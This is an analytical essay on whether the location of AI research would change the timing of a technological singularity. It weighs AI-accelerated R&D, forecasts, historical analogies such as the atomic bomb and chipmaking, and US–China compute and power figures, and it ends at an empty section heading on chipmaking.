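# Does the Country Where AI Research Is Done Change When a Singularity Arrives?

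## What would it mean for a country to change when a singularity arrives?

A technological singularity is the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and drives further change. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized this sense of the word. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that greater-than-human minds would speed up progress enormously, partly by creating even more intelligent minds in even less time, and that existing ways of predicting the future would fail from then on. He thought such minds could arise in several ways, including through computer networks, links between brains and machines, and biology. The current debate is almost entirely about artificial intelligence.

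The older, related term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Good reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. Today the term usually means a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, making progress much faster than human researchers could. The singularity would be the outcome of that period.

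American companies are now at the frontier, the highest level of AI capability reached anywhere at a given time, and Chinese companies follow. Some writers think an intelligence explosion would come at about the same time whichever country did the research. Others think that moving the research, or stopping it in the United States, would shift the date by years. The two groups often have different events in mind.

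### How AI speeds up AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)*, a paper for policymakers, describes a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research add to the effective number of researchers, and this larger workforce then builds better AI systems. The number of human researchers cannot grow this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The loop could still slow down, because experiments need computing power, training needs data, and a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay the rest.

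Progress in AI has three main inputs: compute, better methods and skilled people. Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI, and it depends on chips, data centres and electricity. With more of it, developers can train larger models for longer and run more experiments. Better methods, such as new algorithms and ways of training, get more ability out of the same compute. Skilled people find those methods and decide which experiments to run on scarce chips.

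The inputs multiply each other, which is why it is hard to say what a country loses when it lacks one of them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple version of the arithmetic:

effective compute = training compute × gains from better methods

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives rough growth rates for AI. Training compute for notable frontier models has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, and Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, has informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three. The combined gain is more than thirtyfold a year.

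To double that overall pace without buying chips any faster, a company has to improve its methods more than twice as fast, to make up for compute growing no faster than before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and the growth rates above give about 2.7. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery varies with the square root of each, so making it two to three times faster with no extra compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten times, because the easier discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace.

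The same rule applies to countries. A country that doubled its research workforce without adding chips would raise its pace of discovery by about 41 per cent. Doubling the chips alone would have the same effect, while doubling both would double the pace.

There is now evidence that the loop has started. The most direct so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from an investigation inside the company by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Anthropic estimates that its model leads about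 a quarter of the company's research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also disputes the 80 per cent figure, arguing that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Accounting for that extra compute brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. The disagreement affects which country would have the advantage. It would be whichever can use the best model internally if AI labour explains most of the acceleration, and whichever has the data centres if compute does. In the first case, a lead could reinforce itself.

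### Four meanings of "location"

Saying that AI research happens "in" a country can mean that the researchers work there, the computers run there, its law governs the company, or factories there make the chips. For an AI company these are often different countries, whereas the equivalents for a car manufacturer in 1950 would mostly have been the same country.

Google DeepMind, for example, depends on several countries. Its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American and answers to American courts and regulators. It trains its models in Google's data centres, many of which are in the United States. Google designs its own AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

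Whether DeepMind's work counts as British research depends on which disruption one expects. If Britain stopped issuing visas to foreign scientists, the London office would suffer, but Google could hire the same people in California and the computers would run as before. An American law against training larger models would bind DeepMind's American parent company, so the London researchers would lose their largest projects even if British law stayed the same. A blockade of Taiwan would cut the supply of new chips to DeepMind and nearly all of its American rivals, though existing data centres would keep running.

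In November 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, stopped shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Verge report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips to limit Chinese use of data centres outside China. An American rule could therefore have stopped a Chinese company from training a model in Malaysia with Chinese researchers, Malaysian electricity and chips from Taiwan.

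Each sense of location affects the date through a different input. Where researchers work affects how productive they are and how quickly their ideas reach competitors. Where the computers are affects how soon a company can get electricity and permits, and which government could switch the machines off. The governing law can slow, subsidise or forbid a company's work. Chip manufacturing limits compute for every country that buys from the same factories, so it may affect the date a great deal but create little difference between those countries.

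A company can also change some of these more easily than others. Researchers can move in months, and a company that wanted to escape regulation or nationalisation might move its headquarters too. Data centres take longer to replace, and chip factories longer still.

### Three different hypotheticals

Asking whether the country matters means comparing what will happen with what would have happened otherwise. The counterfactual delay is how much later a milestone would come if the research were done elsewhere. People in the debate consider at least three alternatives to what will happen, and they often use evidence about one in arguments about another.

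The mildest change is a small relocation. A few hundred researchers leave California for Zurich, or an American company opens a large office in Toronto. The leading country keeps most of its people and nearly all of its compute. The researchers who move may keep the same employer and log in to the same machines. The effect on when a singularity arrives depends on how much more or less productive they become, and on any disruption from the move. Even a large change in their output would be a small change in the world's, so the arrival date would probably move very little.

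A stop by the leading country is a much bigger event. Suppose the United States halted frontier research and other countries carried on. The date would then depend on the strongest follower, meaning a country behind the leader that is trying to catch up. Two facts about the follower matter: its lag, which is the number of months it takes to match what the leader could already do, and its pace once the leader has stopped. If the leader was M months from the milestone, and the follower has a lag of L months and moves at a fraction p of the leader's pace, then

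delay = (M + L) / p − M

If a leader two years from a milestone dropped out, a follower eight months behind would reach it eight months late at the leader's pace, but forty months late at half that pace. These numbers are illustrative, and a constant pace is a poor description of an intelligence explosion, but they show why a short lag does not guarantee a short delay. Followers can stay close partly because they learn from the leader's published methods and from the outputs of its models, so a follower might slow down once the leader was gone. It might also speed up if the leader's researchers emigrated or its chips went on sale.

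The third alternative changes the past so that another country led from the start. Today's lag is almost useless as evidence here, because China's position in 2026 reflects years of American investment and export controls, and a history in which China led would have had different investment and quite possibly different controls. The United States might have been the follower, with a follower's advantages. When a singularity would arrive in this history depends on whether the other country could have raised the money, attracted the scientists and bought or built the chips over ten or fifteen years, and on how much the rest of the world would have contributed in any case. It also depends on when the alternative history begins. A country that took the lead in 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, would have had far longer to build an industry than one that took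 it in 2022.

So someone can consistently believe that moving a laboratory would hardly change when a singularity arrives, that an American halt tomorrow would delay it by several years, and that a world with a different leader since 2012 would have reached the same point at roughly the same time. When one country holds large stocks of chips and expertise, a sudden stop there causes a long delay, but another country might have built up similar stocks given the time. It could also be that a halt now would cause little delay even though a different leader since 2012 would have been much slower, because a follower may be able to finish work that it could never have started.

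### How large a shift would be material?

Whether six months is a long delay depends partly on how well anyone can predict the date, and current forecasts are very far apart.

The earliest serious forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

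A broader panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of it happening after 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

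Part of the gap comes from the milestones. AI could take over AI research well before it outperforms good professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. The panel also answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic, and its forecasts have leaned towards slow progress. Every group's median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours, with 80 per cent reliability. A model had already passed the three-hour mark when the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too.

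That is a reason to take the early dates seriously, though they are not stable either. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the expected date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 after a single quarter's evidence. The group's November forecast relies heavily on one report about one company, and its methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

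A national effect of a few months on the date is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Ordinary news moved the AI Futures forecasts by about a year and a half in one quarter, and the middle half of the expert panel's probability covers 26 years. A shift of several years is material on almost any view, because it is longer than the entire time remaining in the AI Futures forecasts and long enough for a government to pass laws or negotiate a treaty. The threshold for a material change should probably be somewhere between one and two years.

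A few months could still decide which country reaches a singularity first. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. At that speed, a country six months behind would still have much weaker systems when the leader got there, even though the date of the world's first singularity had hardly changed.

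## Would the technology arrive anyway, whichever country did the research?

Many people think the country does not matter because they believe a technology this valuable will come whatever any one government does. That belief is older than the current AI rivalry between the United States and China. Its best-known defenders are Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose arguments support different conclusions about when the technology will arrive.

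### If one country stops, another continues

Vinge argued in 1993 that if a singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so he expected progress to continue even if every government understood and feared the danger. Forbidding such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument about motives gives good reason to expect that several countries will want the technology, but a country can want it long before it can build it. If the leading country bans the research and the only other country trying is ten years behind, that country still gets there first, as Vinge predicted, but about ten years later than the leader would have. A ban has little effect on the date only if another country is close behind and has the people and machines to finish the work without depending on the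 leader for either. Vinge did not need to show that such a country existed, because he was answering people who hoped to avoid the singularity altogether, and they would still count a ten-year delay as a failure.

China may now be that country. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, as a goal of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and institutes, and the national government. It adds that DeepSeek became prominent with less compute and less lead time than its rivals, so Chinese organisations may have routes to AGI that rely less on data and chips. China certainly has the motive that Vinge expected, but it is harder to tell whether it could build AGI without American research to learn from.

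### Kurzweil's curves

Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil generalized this pattern of steady improvement into a law.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plotted how many instructions per second a thousand dollars would buy on 49 well-known computing machines of the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years early in the century and about every year by the end. The trend continued as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, and then to integrated circuits. Kurzweil thought that economic competition drove this progress and that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop it. He wrote that regulation had had "no measurable effect" on the trends and that even the Great Depression was a "minor blip"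 in the growth of the American economy. A speaker at Transcendent Man LIVE, a public event with Kurzweil, presented the computing curve and said that the world wars and the Cold War had not disrupted it either.

At least one of these events, the Second World War, did disturb the curve, which weakens the case that a change of country might not. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices and found a major break in the trend around the war. His earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that computing improved perhaps tenfold over the century before the war, then by close to 50 per cent a year from 1940 to 2002. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, gave a much larger pre-war gain, a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and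 1940, but also thought that the pace quickened with the electronic computers of the war.

According to the draft's figures, computing power doubled about every thirty years before the war and about every twenty months after it began. If the faster growth had started ten years later and continued at the same rate, computers would have reached nearly every later level about ten years late, and the curve since then would have looked just as smooth. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that the dates were fixed. American factories also escaped damage in the war and received military money, so the war is a poor guide to what happens when the leading country is the one in trouble.

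Computing is a weak test of regulation too, because Kurzweil describes the computer industry as largely unregulated. He reports long delays in fields with more rules. New health technologies waited five to ten years for approval in the United States, and pressure from campaigners held up Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years. Either delay would matter if it applied to a singularity. Kurzweil's best example of research continuing despite restrictions is stem-cell research. After the US government restricted its funding for work on embryonic cells, scientists made quick progress in turning skin cells into other types, Harvard opened a major research centre, and California raised three billion dollars. But nearly all the replacement effort he describes came from inside the United States, so the example is little evidence of whether another country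 could take over.

Even a perfectly smooth curve would leave that open. Kurzweil's points show what notable machines could do, wherever engineers built them, and a world record cannot reveal how much one country contributed or who would have replaced it. The same is true of the model behind the curve. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the price-performance of computers is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build them. Knowledge grows in proportion to that price-performance multiplied by N, the resources that the world devotes to computing. Together these give

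growth of W per year = constant × N × W

with N itself growing exponentially. There is no term for a country, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a country with half of the world's resources drops out for good. N falls by half, and so does the percentage growth rate of knowledge. The other countries' resources keep growing, however, and after one doubling they are as large as the world's total was before. From then on the world repeats the old path with a delay that never exceeds one doubling time of N. If resources double every three years, losing half of them costs at most three years.

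This is a better argument for Kurzweil's side than the smooth curve, but it assumes that the remaining countries keep expanding at the old rate and that they all share one stock of knowledge. If the country that dropped out had also been making the others' machines, N would fall by much more than half.

### Whether and when

Bostrom's argument is the most careful of the three, and it leaves the date open. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

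He reasons that people may still develop a capability even if they neglect the research that leads most directly to it. They may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Something like this happened with neural networks. Companies spent years improving graphics chips for video games, and in 2012 two of those chips were enough to train the network that won a leading image-recognition contest. If a government had banned neural networks in 1995 but allowed video games, most of this preparation would still have happened.

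Bostrom allows for exceptions, since a capability might be possible in principle but too difficult ever to reach, or people might never develop a technology they could have. He also accepts that research funding can bring a capability sooner, and that if history ran again the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time, in a different place, or not at all. All of this is compatible with the conjecture, which doesn't specify how long "eventually" is. Elsewhere in the paper he compares long-range prediction to following a traveller who could be anywhere after an hour but will be at her destination after five.

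The conjecture would hold just as well if a singularity came fifty years late. It therefore counts strongly against the hope that a country could permanently prevent the technology by giving it up, but it doesn't support the claim that the date would be the same whichever country did the research.

### What it costs to move

Vinge and Kurzweil both expected work that stopped in one place to continue in another. *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"*, a 2005 post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, questioned this soon after Kurzweil's book came out. The post's libertarian writer compared Kurzweil's picture of progress to gel in a packet, which flows to wherever the pressure is lowest when bad regulation squeezes it in one part of the world. The writer objected that the amount of gel isn't fixed, because bad government in one country can reduce the world's total freedom and incentive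 to do research, as well as changing where they are. A reader, David Canning, replied that some country will always lack the restrictive rules, and that once the science is established there, it will spread everywhere.

Both could be right. If a country that does 40 per cent of the world's research in a field bans it, and three-quarters of that work moves abroad, the field survives and spreads, as Canning expected. But the world has still lost a tenth of its research in the field, along with whatever time the move took. A loss of that size could easily delay a discovery without being visible on a chart that covers a century.

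Research might also move to a place where it goes faster. In 2009 two Western AI researchers, Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel, thought China could be such a place. De Garis was running a project at Xiamen University to build the country's first artificial brain from 10,000 to 50,000 small neural networks, which would control a robot. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) gives the budget as 10.5 million yuan over four years, or about $1.5 million. *The China Brain Project and the future of industry* (dw2, March 2009), a blog post, reports that someone at an AGI conference suggested AI programmes might move to China to work with de Garis because the American economy was suffering. In an undated interview, *Hugo de Garis*, de Garis said that better salaries and less commercial pressure could attract European professors who were unhappy in the United States.

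Goertzel, who was collaborating with de Garis, spent four weeks in China that summer and reported on it in *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009), on the blog The Multiverse According to Ben. His gut feeling was that AGI research could advance much faster there than elsewhere if a moderate number of Chinese and foreign researchers took it up. He pointed to cheap skilled labour, good university teaching in advanced mathematics, funding bodies that had never lost faith in AI as American ones had, and a central government that could quickly move a great deal of money into a technology. But he also reported that universities kept their disciplines apart, few people had managed complex software projects, junior staff were often reluctant to criticise senior ones, and restrictions on travel and the internet isolated researchers. He predicted that if China failed to take the lead, it would be because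 it had not recruited and kept enough foreign experts.

China has since become the closest follower without many foreign experts, so that part of the prediction looks wrong. Neither of Goertzel's lists mentions chips or the cost of computing. That was reasonable in 2009, when a university could afford the hardware for an ambitious AI project and the best location was wherever good researchers could work well together. Today's frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars. A location's advantages depend on which input is scarce, and that can change within a decade. Goertzel also expected AGI to arrive but thought the choice of country would affect how soon, a possibility that people tend to overlook when they call AGI "inevitable".

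### The atomic bomb

Countries have sometimes tried to develop the same technology at about the same time, and the dates when they succeeded are better evidence than a curve for the whole world. The usual example is the atomic bomb, because the Soviet Union tested one only four years after the United States.

The science behind the atomic bomb began in Europe. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nuclei had split. Physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might release enormous energy. Germany started a uranium project in 1939. In 1941 a British government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the United States to begin serious work on one. By then the knowledge was spread across at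 least four countries, but a bomb also needed huge plants to separate uranium or make plutonium, and only the United States could afford to build both kinds during the war.

| Country | Full-scale bomb programme begins | First chain reaction at home | First bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | December 1942 | July 1945 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | December 1946 | August 1949 |
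| Britain | January 1947 | August 1947 | October 1952 |
| Germany | Never | Never during the war | Never |

Germany had made the original discovery and still had some of the world's best physicists, but its army lost interest in 1942 when a bomb seemed unlikely to be ready in time for the war. Britain put its effort into the American programme. A speaker in Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive, says that Roosevelt and Churchill partly merged the two countries' programmes and that Britain sent a delegation of senior scientists to the United States. Some of them went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. The United States government ran the project, and the factories and money were American, but many of the people who worked on the first bomb came from other countries.

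The Soviet test surprised the West, which suggests that a leading country can misjudge by years how far behind a secretive rival is. According to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, many soldiers and politicians in 1945 expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build one. An article in Physics Today says that the United States had very little information about Soviet progress in the late 1940s, and that estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb varied widely. Max Perutz, a biologist in Britain, remembered in the London Review of Books that the news stunned people who believed Stalin had first heard of the bomb from President Truman in July 1945.

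In fact Stalin had known for some time. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had worked at Los Alamos since 1944 as a member of the British delegation. He later confessed to passing weapon designs to the Soviet Union, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, describes the first Soviet bomb as identical to the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote in a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) that espionage had allowed his side "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases".

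Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly close. In November 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. The Carnegie Corporation reports a less exact estimate from Holloway of months or even years. Without spies, the Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951. Stolen plans did less to speed up the factories. The Soviet team had hoped to finish in two and a half years, but trouble with its plutonium reactor delayed it by another eighteen months.

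The four-year lag still probably understates how late the world's first bomb would have been without an American programme. Stalin ordered the all-out effort on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work. Soviet scientists had the stolen design, and their government was suddenly in a hurry. If the United States had never tried, they would have had neither the design nor the proof, and the leaders of a ruined country would have had less reason to fund the work. Even Britain, with Los Alamos veterans on its staff, needed nearly six years after its decision in 1947 to build a bomb.

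Vinge's argument therefore fails for 1942, when no other country was both willing and able to build the plants. It is much stronger for 1946, when an American halt would hardly have slowed the Soviet programme, because Soviet scientists already had their orders and most of the knowledge they needed.

### Chipmaking

Chipmaking seems to fit Kurzweil's picture. Americans invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, and American companies dominated the industry for two decades. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook them in memory chips. Morris Chang, who had spent twenty-five years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 to manufacture chips that other companies designed. By about 2018 its factories had overtaken Intel's American ones, which had long been the most advanced in the world. The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to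 about 12 per cent in 2020. Chips kept improving throughout, and a graph of transistors per chip doesn't show when the lead in manufacturing moved from the United States to Taiwan.

However, the move took about thirty years, and American companies helped by training many of the engineers, selling the new factories much of their equipment and giving them their largest orders. Leadership can pass from one country to another without slowing progress if trade is open and the newcomer has plenty of time, but a sudden ban or embargo removes both conditions.

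The manufacture of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, never spread in this way. In these machines, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and very smooth mirrors direct the light onto the silicon. American government laboratories did much of the early research, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon had been leaders in older kinds of lithography, but only the Dutch company ASML brought an EUV machine to market. This took about two decades, and ASML relied on German mirrors, a light source from a company in California, and money from its customers. Chipmakers began using the machines for mass production around 2019.

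In the same year the Dutch government, under American pressure, held back the licence that ASML needed to send an EUV machine to China. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, kept using older machines. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an SMIC chip roughly comparable to those TSMC was making in 2018. SMIC was therefore about five years behind, and making chips on the older machines cost more. If ASML had given up on EUV in 2010, no rival would have been close enough to take over soon. Every country's best chips would probably have arrived later, including those that American companies design and Taiwanese and Korean companies make.

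The Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb in four years but never caught up in chips. From the 1960s its engineers copied American chips, often from samples that spies had obtained, and they were still years behind when the country collapsed in 1991. A bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1949, and the Soviet government needed only a few bombs at first and hardly cared what they cost. But a chip design that takes four years to copy is out of date by the time the copy is ready. The factory must also produce chips by the million, cheaply and with very few defects. The skill to do so is spread among thousands of engineers at hundreds of suppliers who improve their own products every year, so spies could not obtain it by stealing designs.

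AI resembles each case in some way. Like the design of the bomb, a new training method can save a follower years of searching, even if it is only a few pages long. The most advanced chips depend on an industry that no country has reproduced alone. A chipmaker gains little by producing the best chip of five years ago, but a follower that reached an intelligence explosion five years late would still have reached it. Losing a leading country would delay AI most if the world lost machinery that other countries could not replace, and least if it lost only ideas that they already had.

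### Weather forecasting by computer

Early computer weather forecasting shows how one technology can have both kinds of dependence. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) traces its spread after 1950, when a team led by the American meteorologist Jules Charney published the first successful forecasts by electronic computer. The team used ENIAC, which the US Army had paid for during the Second World War, and needed about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast. The results were good enough to interest meteorologists around the world.

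Sweden was the first country to produce computer weather forecasts in time to use them, during military exercises in September 1954. The United States followed in 1955, Japan in 1959 and Britain in November 1965. Without Sweden, the world would have had working computer forecasts at most about a year later. But the dates in individual countries were as much as eleven years apart, even though scientists in all four had been able to read the same paper.

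Britain's delay is the most surprising, because it had wartime experience with computers and a large weather service. Its Met Office had to borrow computers until 1959. It had also chosen a more realistic model of the atmosphere, which needed more computing, and the head of the research programme was unenthusiastic about machines doing the forecasting. John Mason became director in 1965 and announced daily computer forecasts within about a month, although his staff had asked for another six to twelve months. Japan lacked computers and money. A group at Tokyo University was publishing research on the new methods within months of Charney's paper, but Japan's weather agency had no suitable machine until it installed an IBM 704 in 1959, and almost a dozen of the group's students left for American universities.

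Sweden's early success owed a great deal to one person, Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had built up meteorology at leading American universities before returning to Stockholm after the war. He invited his former colleagues to visit, and when Sweden's civilian weather service hesitated, he persuaded the air force to pay for the forecasts.

In 1948 the US State Department signalled that it would restrict sales of computers abroad, so the Swedish government built its own. One of them, BESK, was running by December 1953 and was briefly the fastest in the world. A small country could still do this in 1953 by following a design that the mathematician John von Neumann's group in Princeton had shared freely. American influence was therefore much greater than the one-year gap between Sweden and the United States suggests. If American forecasters had stopped work in 1953, Sweden would have carried on and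 the technology would have arrived on the same date. But without any American computer research, Sweden would have had no Princeton design to follow, Japan would have had no IBM machine to buy, and neither would have had Charney's forecasts as proof that the method worked.

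## Which countries have the chips, the money and the electricity?

In 1953 the Swedish government could build one of the world's best computers by itself. A frontier AI project now needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, billions of dollars and as much electricity as a medium-sized city. The United States has most of the world's AI chips and attracts far more private AI investment than China, while China generates far more electricity than any other country.

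Epoch AI, an American research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The writer Dan Wang gives the same ratio in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. These ratios are rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

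The size of the gap differs for other inputs. The model counts below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The investment totals come from the same index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). The power figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
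| Share of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 |
| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 to 1 |

The investment ratio probably exaggerates the difference because it leaves out government money, which matters more in China. American public spending is small by comparison. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, according to public reports cited in *Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project. Chinese companies also have less income to spend. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

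China is strongest in electricity. It generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the American total. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, which is less than 3 per cent of China's average output. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's power build-out could help it narrow the gap in AI. For now, though, China seems to be shorter of chips than of data-centre power, since its data centres have over 40 per cent of the American power capacity but it has only about a seventh as much AI compute as the US. This comparison is uncertain because the power figures include ordinary data centres and, as Everlyn and colleagues note, published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

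Both countries released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI classes a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, was historically important or was widely cited, so the count is a poor measure of how capable each country's best model is.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared it with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei does not publish the site's computing capacity, so they estimated it from satellite images, using the number and size of the cooling units on each building to work out how much computing equipment it could run. Four buildings had heavy cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of equipment, and three of them appeared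 to be running. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

The estimate for the Chinese site at Horinger is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. Colossus 2 has about fourteen times as much. The range of error for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger.

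In August 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Huawei's Horinger site is therefore about 27 months behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, Horinger will be further behind then than it is now.

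Comparing single sites overstates the national gap, since the gap in total compute between the two countries is about half as large. Chinese companies also train models on Nvidia chips, both in China and abroad. But Horinger is a good test of what China can build with a Chinese company's chips, and there the shortage is severe.

### Britain, France, Canada and the Gulf

If the United States has 72 per cent of recent AI compute and China has 10 per cent, the rest of the world has about 18 per cent. Britain, France and Canada each released one notable model in 2025, while South Korea released five. The British figure probably misses some of Google DeepMind's work in London, because Stanford HAI assigns a model to the country where its authors' institution is based, and Google is American.

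Britain has 523 data centres, Canada 337 and France 322. These counts are a poor guide to AI capacity, since Britain and Germany both have more data centres than China, which has 449. Power capacity is a better measure, and data centres in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14 gigawatts, a quarter of the American total. France has a surplus of nuclear electricity and Canada has plentiful hydropower, so both could host many more chips if somebody bought them. British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world.

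Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have cheap energy and large state investment funds, but they need American chips. A US rule of January 2025 would have capped chip exports to most of the world, but the next administration withdrew it before it took effect. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique of the rule from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists both among the countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not derail the worldwide expansion.

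None of these countries could soon replace the United States at the frontier of AI by itself, but any of them could host a large part of an American company's work, because the company would bring its own chips.

### Who makes the chips

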